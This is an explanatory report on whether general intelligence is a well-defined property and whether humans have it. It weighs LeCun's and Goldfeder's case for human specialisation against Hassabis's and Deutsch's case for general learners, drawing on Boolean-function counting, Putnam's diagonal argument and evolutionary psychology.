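# Is general intelligence a well-defined property, and do humans have it?

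## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

General intelligence is the capacity to deal with many different kinds of tasks, as opposed to a talent for one kind, such as arithmetic or chess. Psychologists use the phrase for whatever explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use it for a machine with abilities at least as broad as a person's, which several companies are trying to build and call artificial general intelligence (AGI). *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) gives a typical working definition: the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain of tasks, given enough time and information.

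Two questions about general intelligence are easy to confuse. The first is whether the term names a property definite enough for us to tell if an animal, a person or a program has it, or how much of it they have. The second is whether humans have that property, if the term does name one.

Whether general intelligence is well defined and whether humans have it are separate questions, and their answers can differ. If general intelligence means success at every task that some computer program could in principle carry out, it is well defined, but humans lack it, because nobody can find the prime factors of an arbitrary three-hundred-digit number in their head. If it means "being clever in the way that people are clever", humans trivially have it, but the phrase may be too loose to settle whether an octopus does. So evidence that humans are bad at some task bears on whether they have general intelligence,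 but may not change whether the property is well defined.

Some critics say that the usual way of talking about general intelligence goes in a circle:

1. General intelligence is the kind of intelligence that humans have.
2. Humans are the proof that general intelligence exists.
3. So a machine is general when it matches humans.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues make this charge in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), describing the mistake as "circularly defining generality in human terms, and then asserting humanity as its paradigm". The steps do appear in other work. *What General Intelligence Requires* openly takes the second, calling human intelligence the only instance available for study, though it also proposes a test to separate what any general intelligence would need from what humans merely happen to show. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google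 DeepMind, comes close to the third when he describes AGI as a system able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. Whether the three steps form a vicious circle is a separate question.

### Three senses of "general"

Much of the disagreement is about what "general" means, so this report distinguishes three senses. *Breadth of competence* is the range of tasks a system can already do. *Breadth of learning* is the range of tasks it can learn to do with realistic amounts of time, memory and data. *Universality* is success on all tasks, or on all computable tasks.

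A system can have great breadth of competence and no breadth of learning. An office program with rules written by engineers for ten thousand jobs, from payroll to seating plans, would be broadly competent. If it could not take on another job until an engineer wrote more rules, it would have no breadth of learning. A newborn child, by contrast, can do almost nothing but can learn an enormous amount.

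Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains why people so easily mistake skill for the ability to acquire it. "No one is born knowing chess," he writes, so when a person plays well we can infer that they had the ability to learn chess, and probably many other skills too. The inference fails for a machine. Its makers can give it as much skill as they like at a given task, by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data, so we can infer little from that skill about what else the machine could learn. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a similar gap in AI systems, which can beat an educated adult on tasks that require a lot of knowledge and still score near the minimum on unfamiliar abstract puzzles. Its puzzle scores date from 2025 and machines have improved since, but the distinction doesn't depend on the scores.

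Nothing could have universality in its strictest form, because some tasks have no general method of solution. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses this point to argue against defining AGI as the ability to solve any problem. Restricting universality to computable tasks, meaning those that some program can do, removes this obstacle, but a single agent would still have to handle every one of a vast number of tasks.

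Definitions of AGI differ in these same ways. Goldfeder and colleagues sort them by whether the system must do the tasks out of the box or be able to learn them, and by the scope of the tasks. They list four options for scope: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything humans can do that is important. Together these choices give eight possible definitions, none of which specifies how well the system must perform.

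How well a system performs is separate from how broad its abilities are. In September 2026 Musser noted in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs that learn to continue text) were barely articulate but could attempt many kinds of task. Being better than humans at something does not make a system general in any of the three senses.

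### Tasks, learners and data

A *task distribution* is a set of tasks together with how much each one counts, or how often it occurs. A score for "all-round ability" is an average over tasks, so it depends on these weights. Suppose a calculator scores 1 for long multiplication and 0 for small talk, while a person scores 0.5 and 0.9. If multiplication makes up nine-tenths of the tasks, the calculator averages 0.9 and the person 0.54. If small talk makes up nine-tenths, the calculator averages 0.1 and the person 0.86. The ranking reverses because the weights changed, even though the abilities of the calculator and the person stayed the same. Majumdar's formal version has the same structure, but he also fixes a budget of computation, memory, practice, time and outside tools, so that an agent can't come out ahead just by taking an extremely long time.

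An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data equally well. Suppose a learner has seen three points on a graph, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and must guess the height of the curve at $x = 3$. The straight line $y = x$ passes through all three points and gives 3. The curve $y = x + x(x-1)(x-2)$ also passes through all three, because the extra term is zero at each of them, but it gives 9. Most people choose the line because they prefer simple patterns, and that preference is their inductive bias. The term is not a criticism, since a learner with no bias would have no reason to make any prediction about a case it had not seen.

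An *innate prior* is an inductive bias or expectation that an animal has through evolution and not through its own experience. One possible example is object permanence, the expectation that a ball still exists after it has rolled behind a screen. If babies have this expectation before they have had any chance to learn it, it is an innate prior. If they learn it from months of watching things vanish and come back, it is not innate, although it will guide their later learning in much the same way. People have long disagreed about how much of the human mind is innate, and Chollet describes two extreme views. In one, the mind is a collection of special-purpose mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems. In the other, John Locke's blank slate, the mind is a flexible process that turns any experience into knowledge and skill. Chollet thinks both views are probably wrong.

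Machines get their biases from their designers and most of their knowledge from data. *Labelled data* comes with answers that people have supplied, such as photographs each marked "cat" or "not cat". *Unlabelled data* has no answers attached. Examples are plain text, video, and photographs that nobody has marked. Unlabelled text may still be full of human knowledge, since people wrote it.

In *self-supervised learning*, a machine trains on unlabelled data by taking its targets from the data itself. The program hides part of the data and predicts it from the rest. Given "she put the kettle on to make some", it predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the real one, and adjusts itself to do slightly better next time. Language models learn this way from vast quantities of text. With video, the hidden part might be the next few frames.

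The last term, *Kolmogorov complexity*, comes from mathematics. It is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs a given string of symbols. A string of a million binary digits that repeats 01 half a million times has very low complexity, because a one-line program ("print 01 five hundred thousand times") outputs it. If the digits instead record a million tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the string, because there is no pattern to exploit and the program has to contain the digits more or less outright.

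Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten binary digits shorter than itself. Some strings that look patternless do have short programs, though. For example, a short program can print as many digits of π as anyone wants.

Switching to another programming language changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. No program can calculate the complexity of every string, so in practice people estimate it. The measure gives "simple" an exact meaning, so a learner that tries hypotheses from the shortest program to the longest has a precisely stated inductive bias. Chollet builds his formal definition of intelligence with tools from the same branch of mathematics.

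### Where the word came from

An early use of "general" in AI had a more exact meaning than the word has now. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958; a version written with J. C. Shaw appeared in Computers and Automation in 1959) described the General Problem Solver, or GPS. The program compared its current state with its goal, picked out a difference, looked for an operation that would reduce the difference, and repeated the process. It used this method to prove theorems in symbolic logic and identities in trigonometry, once a programmer had supplied the rules of each subject. Newell, Shaw and Simon called it general because they had separated the problem-solving methods from the subject matter, so the same methods worked for both subjects. They did not base the name on the range of human abilities, although they had modelled the program on students thinking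 aloud. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, did use the human brain as the measure when he wrote of "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races. He meant systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. Few people noticed the term. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on ambitious approaches to AI (published in 2005 according to Goertzel, 2007 according to IBM). Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", without knowing of Gubrud's paper as far as the published account shows. In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says that he liked the echo of the psychologists' "g factor" (a single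 statistical summary of the tendency of test scores to rise and fall together) and disliked the rival term "strong AI", partly because philosophers already used it for a claim about machines having minds.

The meaning of "AGI" has kept changing since. Musser reports that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. He also quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who finds that many people now use "AGI" to mean a machine that is far beyond human ability or conscious. A claim that AGI is near, already here or impossible is therefore hard to assess until the speaker defines the term.

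### The three positions

Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who long worked at Meta, and his co-authors Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argue that human intelligence is specialised and looks general to humans only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Hassabis replied to LeCun in December 2025 that human brains are extremely general, because a system of their kind can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* records the exchange. Chollet, Majumdar and Goertzel, who differ on much else, treat generality as a matter of degree or as something a system has only relative to a stated range of tasks.

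Hassabis's claim does not fit neatly into any of the three senses. Like breadth of learning, it is about learning, but it removes the realistic limits on time, memory and data and, like universality, covers everything computable.

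## The case that human intelligence is specialised

Yann LeCun has objected to the phrase "general intelligence" for years. In a 2019 interview (AI Podcast, *Yann LeCun*), he said that human intelligence is "nothing like general". In a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that his colleagues at Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence" because "AGI" was a misnomer. LeCun claims that people are good at the tasks that mattered for their survival, that these are a tiny part of all possible tasks, and that people don't notice the rest. He doesn't deny that people are clever or quick to learn.

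### Counting what a brain could compute

LeCun calls his main argument a "quasi-mathematical demonstration". The optic nerve of one eye has about a million fibres. LeCun treats each fibre as either on or off, so that the brain receives a string of a million bits. To recognise certain patterns, the brain has to answer yes to those strings and no to all others. A rule that gives a yes or a no for every possible input is called a Boolean function. LeCun asks how many of these functions exist, and how many a visual system could compute.

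With two fibres there are four possible inputs: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A function has to give a yes or a no to each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. With three fibres there are 8 inputs and $2^8 = 256$ functions. In general, $n$ fibres allow $2^n$ inputs and $2^{2^n}$ functions. For a million fibres, this gives

$$2^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{301{,}030} \text{ inputs and } 2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}} \text{ functions.}$$

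(The transcript of the interview gives $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ as the number of functions, but that is the number of inputs. The correct figure makes LeCun's point stronger.)

LeCun gives no figure for the brain, but we can work out a rough upper limit. Suppose a brain has $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that 32 bits are enough to record the strength of each one. Then $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ bits describe all the strengths together, and the brain has at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ possible settings. If each setting computes one function, the share of functions within reach is at most

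$$\frac{2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}}{2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}} = 2^{\,3.2 \times 10^{15} - 2^{1{,}000{,}000}}.$$

The first number in the exponent has 16 digits and the second has more than 300,000, so the subtraction hardly changes the second. The share is so close to zero that a better estimate of the number of synapses would make no meaningful difference.

The brain has too few settings to represent every possible yes/no rule, even for inputs much smaller than a million bits. There are $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, black-and-white pictures on a grid of 8 by 8 squares, and specifying an arbitrary yes/no rule for them takes one bit per picture. That is nearly six thousand times as many bits as we allowed the brain.

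So humans do not have universality, if universality means being able to learn every function. But neither does any other physical system. A machine that stored one bit on each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe could not learn every function on a 17 by 17 grid of black and white squares, which allows about $10^{87}$ pictures. Every animal and every possible computer covers a vanishing share of the functions on a million bits, so the count doesn't show that humans are narrow compared with anything else. It is also a poor way to rank systems, since our limit of 400 terabytes for the brain would put a person level with twenty large hard disks.

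LeCun says that people nevertheless seem very adaptable because we can't imagine tasks outside our comprehension. He compares this with a container of gas. We can measure its pressure, volume and temperature, which are related by a simple equation, but we lack the vastly larger amount of information contained in the positions and speeds of all its molecules. Physicists call this missing information entropy. LeCun suggests that the molecules may be moving in a highly structured way that we are "not wired to perceive". Likewise, functions we can't learn look like noise to us, so we don't count our inability to learn them as a failure.

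Some functions could look like noise to humans and still have a pattern. A well-encrypted message, for example, looks like noise to anyone without the key, although it has a short and exact description. But nearly all Boolean functions really are noise. Each one amounts to a list of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ answers, and nearly all such lists have no description much shorter than themselves. Seeing a billion of the answers in a typical list would not help a human, or any other learner, guess the next one. To show that humans are narrow in an interesting way, LeCun needs patterns that some other system could learn and humans could not, and the count of functions doesn't show how many of those there are.

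### A scrambled optic nerve

In the same interview, LeCun does give an example of such a pattern. He imagines cutting someone's optic nerve and inserting a device that permanently connects each incoming fibre to a randomly chosen outgoing one. No information is lost, and a computer with a list of which fibre went where could restore the picture. The list would need about twenty bits per fibre, or 2.5 megabytes in all. Yet he predicts that the person would never learn to see as well as other people, even if the operation took place in infancy.

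His reason is that nerve cells in the visual cortex connect mainly to cells close by. This suits the real world, where neighbouring points usually belong to the same object. After the scrambling, signals from neighbouring points arrive far apart in the cortex, at cells that aren't connected to one another.

The argument from scrambled pictures is better than the argument from counting, because it is about breadth of learning and some learners would pass its test. The simplest kind of artificial neural network, in which every input connects to every unit in the first layer, learns from scrambled pictures just as well as from normal ones, because nothing in its design depends on which points are neighbours. On normal pictures, it usually does worse than a network with local connections. Human vision has an inductive bias that helps it learn quickly in our world but would make it learn poorly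 in a scrambled one, so it is reasonable to call it specialised.

However, nobody has performed the operation, so the result is a prediction. The visual cortex is also only part of a person, so someone who couldn't learn to see through the device might still work out how it had rearranged the fibres and write a program to undo it.

### Chess, cats and bats

Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two things people may mean when they call humans general. They may mean that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly, or that a human can train for any task, from plumbing to mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues use chess to argue against both. An ordinary adult can't play like a grandmaster, and even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best player in history, is much weaker than a program that is now fairly easy to write. They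 conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

LeCun explained on a podcast in December 2025 why people are weak at chess, as The Decoder reports. Strong play depends on exploring a tree of possible moves, and people lack the speed and memory to do that. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking ahead three moves by each side means considering $35^6$ sequences, or about 1.8 billion. People examine a few of them and rely on judgement for the rest. In February 2026 LeCun said humans are also terrible at planning routes and solving equations, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

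These examples are mostly about how well humans perform, and much less about how many kinds of task they can take on. Carlsen did learn chess, which played no part in human evolution. And if losing to a better player meant that you weren't any good at chess, today's best program would stop being good at chess as soon as somebody wrote a stronger one. Something narrower does follow from LeCun's point about memory. Some tasks need so much search that no amount of practice will bring an unaided person up to a useful standard, and those tasks lie outside human breadth of learning. (Hassabis's reply was that the amazing thing is that humans invented chess at all.)

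Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Things that people find effortless, such as walking, are hard for computers, while some things that people find difficult, such as chess, are much easier. The usual explanation is that walking and seeing evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so we do them without noticing how complicated they are. LeCun often makes the point with animals, saying that no robot can yet do what a cat can. The description of the December podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), lists dog-level intelligence as the hardest problem in AI, ahead of human-level intelligence.

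Moravec's paradox is that computers often do well at tasks people find hard, such as chess, and badly at tasks people find easy, such as walking. It bears on breadth of competence because people who list what an intelligent being can do tend to include algebra and leave out crossing a cluttered room, so their sense of how much the list covers is unreliable. But a creature that walks easily and plays chess with difficulty can still do both. The contrast is also less sharp than the paradox suggests, because chess wasn't easy for early computers. Yann LeCun recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, predicted in the 1960s that a computer would be the world's best player within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

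Other animals have abilities that humans lack. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which bats use to find their way by listening to echoes. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, collected many more examples in their 2002 chapter *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*. Desert ants wander far for food over ground with few landmarks, then walk home in a straight line. Male mice often kill pups that aren't theirs. Mating starts a timer in a male's nervous system that counts the days of a pregnancy, so he stops killing pups shortly before his own could be born.

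Animals can do many things that lie well outside the human breadth of competence, but humans seem to have a greater breadth of learning. People learn to navigate by the stars, as some migrating birds do, and some blind people learn a coarse form of echolocation by clicking their tongues, whereas there is no sign that a bat could learn to navigate like an ant.

If Goldfeder and colleagues are right about blind spots, the feeling of being general is not evidence that humans are general, but we would still need other evidence to show that humans are narrow. Some blind spots can also be overcome with instruments. Humans can't hear most of the calls that bats use for echolocation, but in 1938 G. W. Pierce and Donald Griffin picked them up with an electronic detector. There may be other blind spots that no instrument will ever reveal, though nobody could give an example of one.

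### The argument from evolution

Long before LeCun, evolutionary psychologists argued that the mind is specialised. Their argument starts from the definition of an adaptation as a trait that natural selection shaped for a particular function. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, points out that any description of an adaptation has to include, at least implicitly, the particular features of past environments that it is adapted to. It seems to follow that nothing could be an adaptation for solving problems in general, because our ancestors only ever faced specific problems, such as finding water, choosing a mate or escaping a leopard. A method that works for one of these may be useless for the others.

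Another argument is that an animal with no specialised mechanisms could not tell which actions or problems mattered, which *Evolution of Domain-Generality* describes as a problem of relevance. Even with only ten options at each step, the animal would face $10^{20}$ possible sequences of twenty steps, far too many to try. It would also have no reason to treat hunger as something to fix, and no standard by which eating was a success.

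An animal that learned about poisons purely by trial and error, for example, might die from its first mistake. Cosmides and Tooby note that rats test new foods with strategies so sophisticated that they routinely outwit exterminators.

The argument works well against the blank slate, but it leaves open how much specialisation a mind needs. A few drives and some inductive biases might be enough. Cosmides and Tooby think that humans have hundreds of specialised programs, for purposes such as learning grammar, avoiding incest and judging other people's status. Critics don't accept that evolutionary reasoning can establish this. In a survey of the field, the philosopher David Buller presents the main argument, which is that our ancestors faced many different problems and no single general mechanism could have solved them all. He then argues that the conclusion is mistaken. Dickins (2003), in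 *What can evolutionary psychology tell us about cognitive architecture?*, objects that an analysis of adaptations is always about behaviour. It can show that our ancestors had to avoid bad food and find their way home, but not whether they used one mechanism or two.

It is also unclear what counts as specialised. *Domains, Brains and Evolution* notes that psychologists have no widely agreed definition of a "domain", and proposes that a domain is an adaptive problem or a set of suitably related ones. That helps, but the answer still depends on how finely we divide the problems. A mechanism for finding food is specialised if finding food is one problem among many, but fairly general if finding berries, tracking deer and digging for roots are separate problems.

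Even if the mind does contain the hundreds of specialised programs that Cosmides and Tooby propose, human intelligence may not be narrow. They distinguish *dedicated intelligence*, the ability to solve a fixed set of problems, from *improvisational intelligence*, the ability to improvise solutions to new ones, and say that humans have both. They find it hard to see how improvisational intelligence could evolve, but they suggest an explanation. The more specialised programs a mind has, the wider the range of problems it can solve. If it also has machinery for combining their results, and for tracking which information is true only in a particular place or for a limited time, it may be able to handle situations that none of the programs evolved for.

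A specialised mechanism can greatly broaden what a child is able to learn. A mechanism for acquiring grammar, for example, would be about as specialised as a mental mechanism could be, since it would only help children learn to talk. But a child who can talk can take lessons in baking, chess or tax law.

Some large AI models also send each query to a specialised subset of their internal parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues cite this as evidence that specialisation works better than generality. But each model as a whole can answer an extremely wide range of queries. A mind made of specialised parts can be broad or narrow, so we can't tell how much it can learn from the fact that its parts are specialised.

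### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to replace the goal of generality with what they call *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform tasks outside the human range that have "utility". They would measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills and tasks. They reject checklists of abilities because the number of possible skills is unlimited, so the testing would never end.

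Another argument for SAI is that concentrating effort on one problem can produce better results. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, made its major advance through design and training aimed at that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system with limited resources could match specialists at both predicting protein shapes and folding laundry, or even at either one. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but performance can get worse when the tasks compete for a model's capacity.

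SAI is a demanding standard for breadth of learning. A system that could learn to beat humans at everything humans do would learn at least as broadly as humanity, which is roughly what many people mean by AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that they are only arguing about a word. They reply that words matter when they define a field's goal, and that calling humans general has led people to aim at imitating them. They may be right, but part of the disagreement between supporters of SAI and supporters of AGI is still about what to call the same machine.

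The proposed measure needs more detail before anyone could use it. Speed could mean hours, number of examples or energy used, and these can give different rankings. If it means hours, a company could raise its system's score by buying more chips. Earlier learning also affects speed, since somebody who knows Spanish will pick up Portuguese quickly without being an unusually fast learner. Chollet's definition of intelligence, which the paper calls the most similar to its own, takes account of prior knowledge and experience, but speed alone does not.

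The larger gap is that "utility" is left undefined, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge. They included the word to exclude endless useless tasks. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidate definitions, but consider the choice largely separate from their argument. The paper is also inconsistent about the human half of the definition. The abstract requires only the ability to surpass humans at anything *important* that they can do, while the later definition covers any task.

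The choice of how to define utility affects which system ranks higher, just as the weights did for the calculator and the person. Suppose system A learns office tasks much faster than system B, but household tasks much more slowly. A definition based on wages would give little weight to unpaid housework and rank A higher, while a vote among parents of small children might well rank B higher.

SAI therefore has the same difficulty about range as generality. Anyone comparing two systems for SAI has to decide which tasks count and how much weight to give each. They can then measure how quickly each system learns those tasks, but they could equally well measure how many of the tasks it can learn and call the result its generality.

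## The case that humans are general learners

Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. The Decoder reports that Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns from. He still claimed that brains can learn anything computable, based on a comparison with Turing machines. He also argued that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

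In blog posts from 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, which suits the argument from inventions. An optimiser steers the world towards outcomes that rank high in its preferences, and Yudkowsky measures its power by how few of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one it achieves. A Rubik's cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ positions and only one of them is solved, so solving it counts for $\log_2(4.3 \times 10^{19})$, or about 65 bits. A cube-solving robot can achieve those 65 bits but can't do anything else. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, whereas a person who watches both can learn to build either. On this definition humans can be general without succeeding in every domain, though it includes no threshold for how many domains are enough.

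The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, goes further and calls people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any other being could. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can imitate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI could, apart from limits of speed and memory, which he expects technology to remove.

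### Running a program and learning one

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. For example, a machine that adds one to a binary number starts at the right-hand digit and follows two rules. If it reads a 1, it changes it to 0 and moves one place left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. These rules turn 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

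Anyone with pencil and paper can follow these rules, and could follow a much longer table in the same way. Nearly all computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which says that such a table exists for every function that any step-by-step method could compute. So a patient person with enough paper and time could compute anything computable. In Naval (2024), *The Deutsch Files II*, Deutsch concludes that aliens might have faster computers with more memory than ours, but none that could compute something ours can't.

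LeCun conceded much of this in his reply to Hassabis. He said that a properly trained person with an unlimited supply of pens and paper is clearly Turing complete, or able to run any program, but is horribly inefficient at most problems. If a chess program takes ten billion elementary steps to choose a move, a person doing one step a second without a break would need more than three hundred years for each move. Given enough time, that person would beat Carlsen without understanding why any of the moves were good.

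Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, later called it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing complete. That is consistent with LeCun's concession if having paper to write on makes the difference, since a brain alone has limited memory. Their main reply is that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite.

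Very simple systems can also be Turing complete. Rule 110 is an endless row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 1 unless it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, or it and both its neighbours are all 1. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation if somebody sets up the starting row correctly, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Similarly, a new laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it can't learn a broad range of things until somebody installs a program that learns.

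Hassabis says that brains can *learn* anything computable, which requires more than the ability to run programs. Someone learning a pattern must work out the rule from examples alone, without being given the instructions that a program provides.

### A pattern that a given learner can't learn

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable learner can learn every computable pattern. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam said such a rule should be computable and should eventually detect any computable pattern. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short modern proof that no predictor can meet both conditions.

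The proof constructs a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each digit is the opposite of what the learner predicts. For example, a simple learner might predict whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie.

| Digits so far | Prediction | Actual next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The sequence is 10101..., which a child could continue, yet this learner gets every digit wrong. We could improve the learner by adding a rule that if there are at least two digits and they have alternated so far, it predicts that they will keep alternating. But the new learner has its own opposite sequence, which begins 1001 and then continues 101010.... Every further improvement will have the same problem, because adding an instruction to flip each prediction turns any learner's program into a program for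 its opposite sequence.

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, first presented in 2006, Legg (2018) proves that the program for the opposite sequence is at most a fixed amount longer than the learner's own. So a simple learner fails on some simple pattern. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem, because another program can estimate the learner's probabilities and always pick the digit with the lower one. The learner then does no better than tossing a coin.

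If a person's predictions are computable, as Hassabis's comparison with a Turing machine implies, then there is a computable sequence that this person would never learn to predict. Nobody could write it out in practice, because that would require a perfect simulation of the person, but its existence means that Hassabis's claim can't be literally true of any one learner. This holds even with his proviso about enough time, memory and data, because Legg's proof allows the learner unlimited amounts of all three.

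In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method that does learn every computable sequence. It considers all computable hypotheses at once and gives more weight to those that predict well. But the method is not computable, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) applies Putnam's argument to the method's computable approximations, each of which must miss some computable pattern.

### What a learner can still master

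A learner with enough computing power can learn to predict any sequence that some program of at most $n$ binary digits can produce within a fixed time for each new digit. There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ such programs. The learner runs them all, discards any that have been too slow or have produced a wrong digit, and predicts whatever most of the remaining programs produce next.

Each time the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining programs were wrong too, so it discards them. The correct program is never discarded, so the learner makes at most $n$ mistakes. With $n = 20$, it starts with about two million programs and makes at most twenty mistakes, however long the sequence.

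This doesn't contradict Putnam. A program that generates the opposite of whatever the learner predicts would have to imitate the learner. The learner runs all the other programs at every step, so imitating it would exceed the time limit. It can learn every sequence within the limit, but doing so takes much more computation than the limit allows.

The work grows very quickly with $n$. For $n = 100$ there are about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ programs, and a computer that checked a billion billion per second would take about 80,000 years to predict one digit. A person who recognises a tune or works out the rules of a card game doesn't check every program. People must have inductive biases that lead them to a few promising hypotheses, and those biases help with some patterns more than others.

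Legg proves a similar result without the time limit. His learner has built into it the number of programs of at most $n$ digits that produce output forever, which is how many it has to wait for. He also proves that any learner able to master all these sequences must be about as complex as the most complex of them. That complexity has to be built in, because the learner can't get it by watching the sequence. So an extremely broad learner can't also be extremely simple, even with unlimited time and data.

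A version of Hassabis's claim is true with a limit in place, but that version doesn't cover everything computable. The comparison with a Turing machine also doesn't show how high the limit is for people.

Hassabis could also reply that he spoke of what an *architecture* can learn. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg discusses the difference between an architecture and a particular learner that uses it. For example, one architecture takes a list of hypotheses and always predicts with the first one that fits the data. Some learner with this architecture can learn any given computable pattern, because we can put the right hypothesis on its list. But no program can generate a list of all the computable patterns and nothing else, so every computable learner of this kind misses some of them.

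If Hassabis means that for every pattern, some possible brain would learn it, Putnam's argument doesn't refute him. But that claim is much weaker than the claim that one person could learn every pattern. Putnam thought of hypotheses as coming from outside the method, proposed by scientists, and most of the ideas a person considers do come from other people.

### Universal explainers

Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch thinks that people learn by guessing at explanations and then criticising their guesses, rather than by extrapolating from data. Putnam's argument still applies to their predictions, since it covers any computable way of predicting the next digit from past ones, including guesswork and criticism. But Deutsch's main claim is about understanding, and you might understand an explanation that you could never have found. For example, if someone showed you how a program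 generates the opposite of your own predictions, you might understand it.

Deutsch needs more than Turing completeness to show that people can understand every explanation. In the 2022 interview *David Deutsch*, Patel got him to divide his case into hardware and software. The hardware part is that brains are Turing complete. Deutsch guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. If so, the hardware isn't what makes people special, and the argument rests on their software, meaning their ability to create explanations. The theory of computation doesn't guarantee that this ability extends to every explanation.

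The astronomer Martin Rees thinks that human understanding may have limits. Apes can't understand quantum mechanics, and some theories may be as far beyond us. David Deutsch replies that any special hardware needed to understand such a theory would just be another computer, so we could build a device that did the same job and connect it to the brain. If he is right, people with the device could understand the theory. Rees could accept this and still say that people without it would never learn the theory, and the question here is how broadly people can learn as they are.

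Patel also objected that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey. He said people at that level can't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, unless they had brain damage. He thinks they lack the necessary culture and interest, and compared them to a friend who could learn Mandarin but will never want to badly enough.

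The historical evidence on reading supports Deutsch. Several countries have gone from mostly illiterate to almost entirely literate within a century, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. But if every failure to learn is attributed to a lack of culture or interest, no failure could count against his theory. The theory would be easier to test if he said how much teaching and motivation should be enough.

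### Reading, algebra and flying

Another argument, which doesn't depend on Turing machines, is that humans can learn skills their ancestors never needed. Writing is about five thousand years old, and until the last two centuries most people's ancestors couldn't read. Algebra is more recent, and powered flight dates from 1903. Natural selection can't have given us mechanisms specifically for any of these, but ordinary people learn them in a few years. This is good evidence against the idea that humans can only learn what evolution prepared them for.

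Someone who thinks humans are specialised can reply that new skills reuse old mechanisms. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that reading takes over part of the visual system that originally recognised objects, and that writing systems have come to use shapes it recognises easily. On this view, people invented scripts that suited the brains they had, rather than becoming able to read any possible script.

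Dehaene's theory explains how people can learn to read without having evolved to do it, but it doesn't show that they are narrow learners. A mechanism that can switch from recognising animals to recognising letters is more flexible than one that can't. The theory does suggest that new skills may be easier to learn when they resemble old ones, so people's ability to read is weaker evidence that they can learn tasks that resemble nothing in our past.

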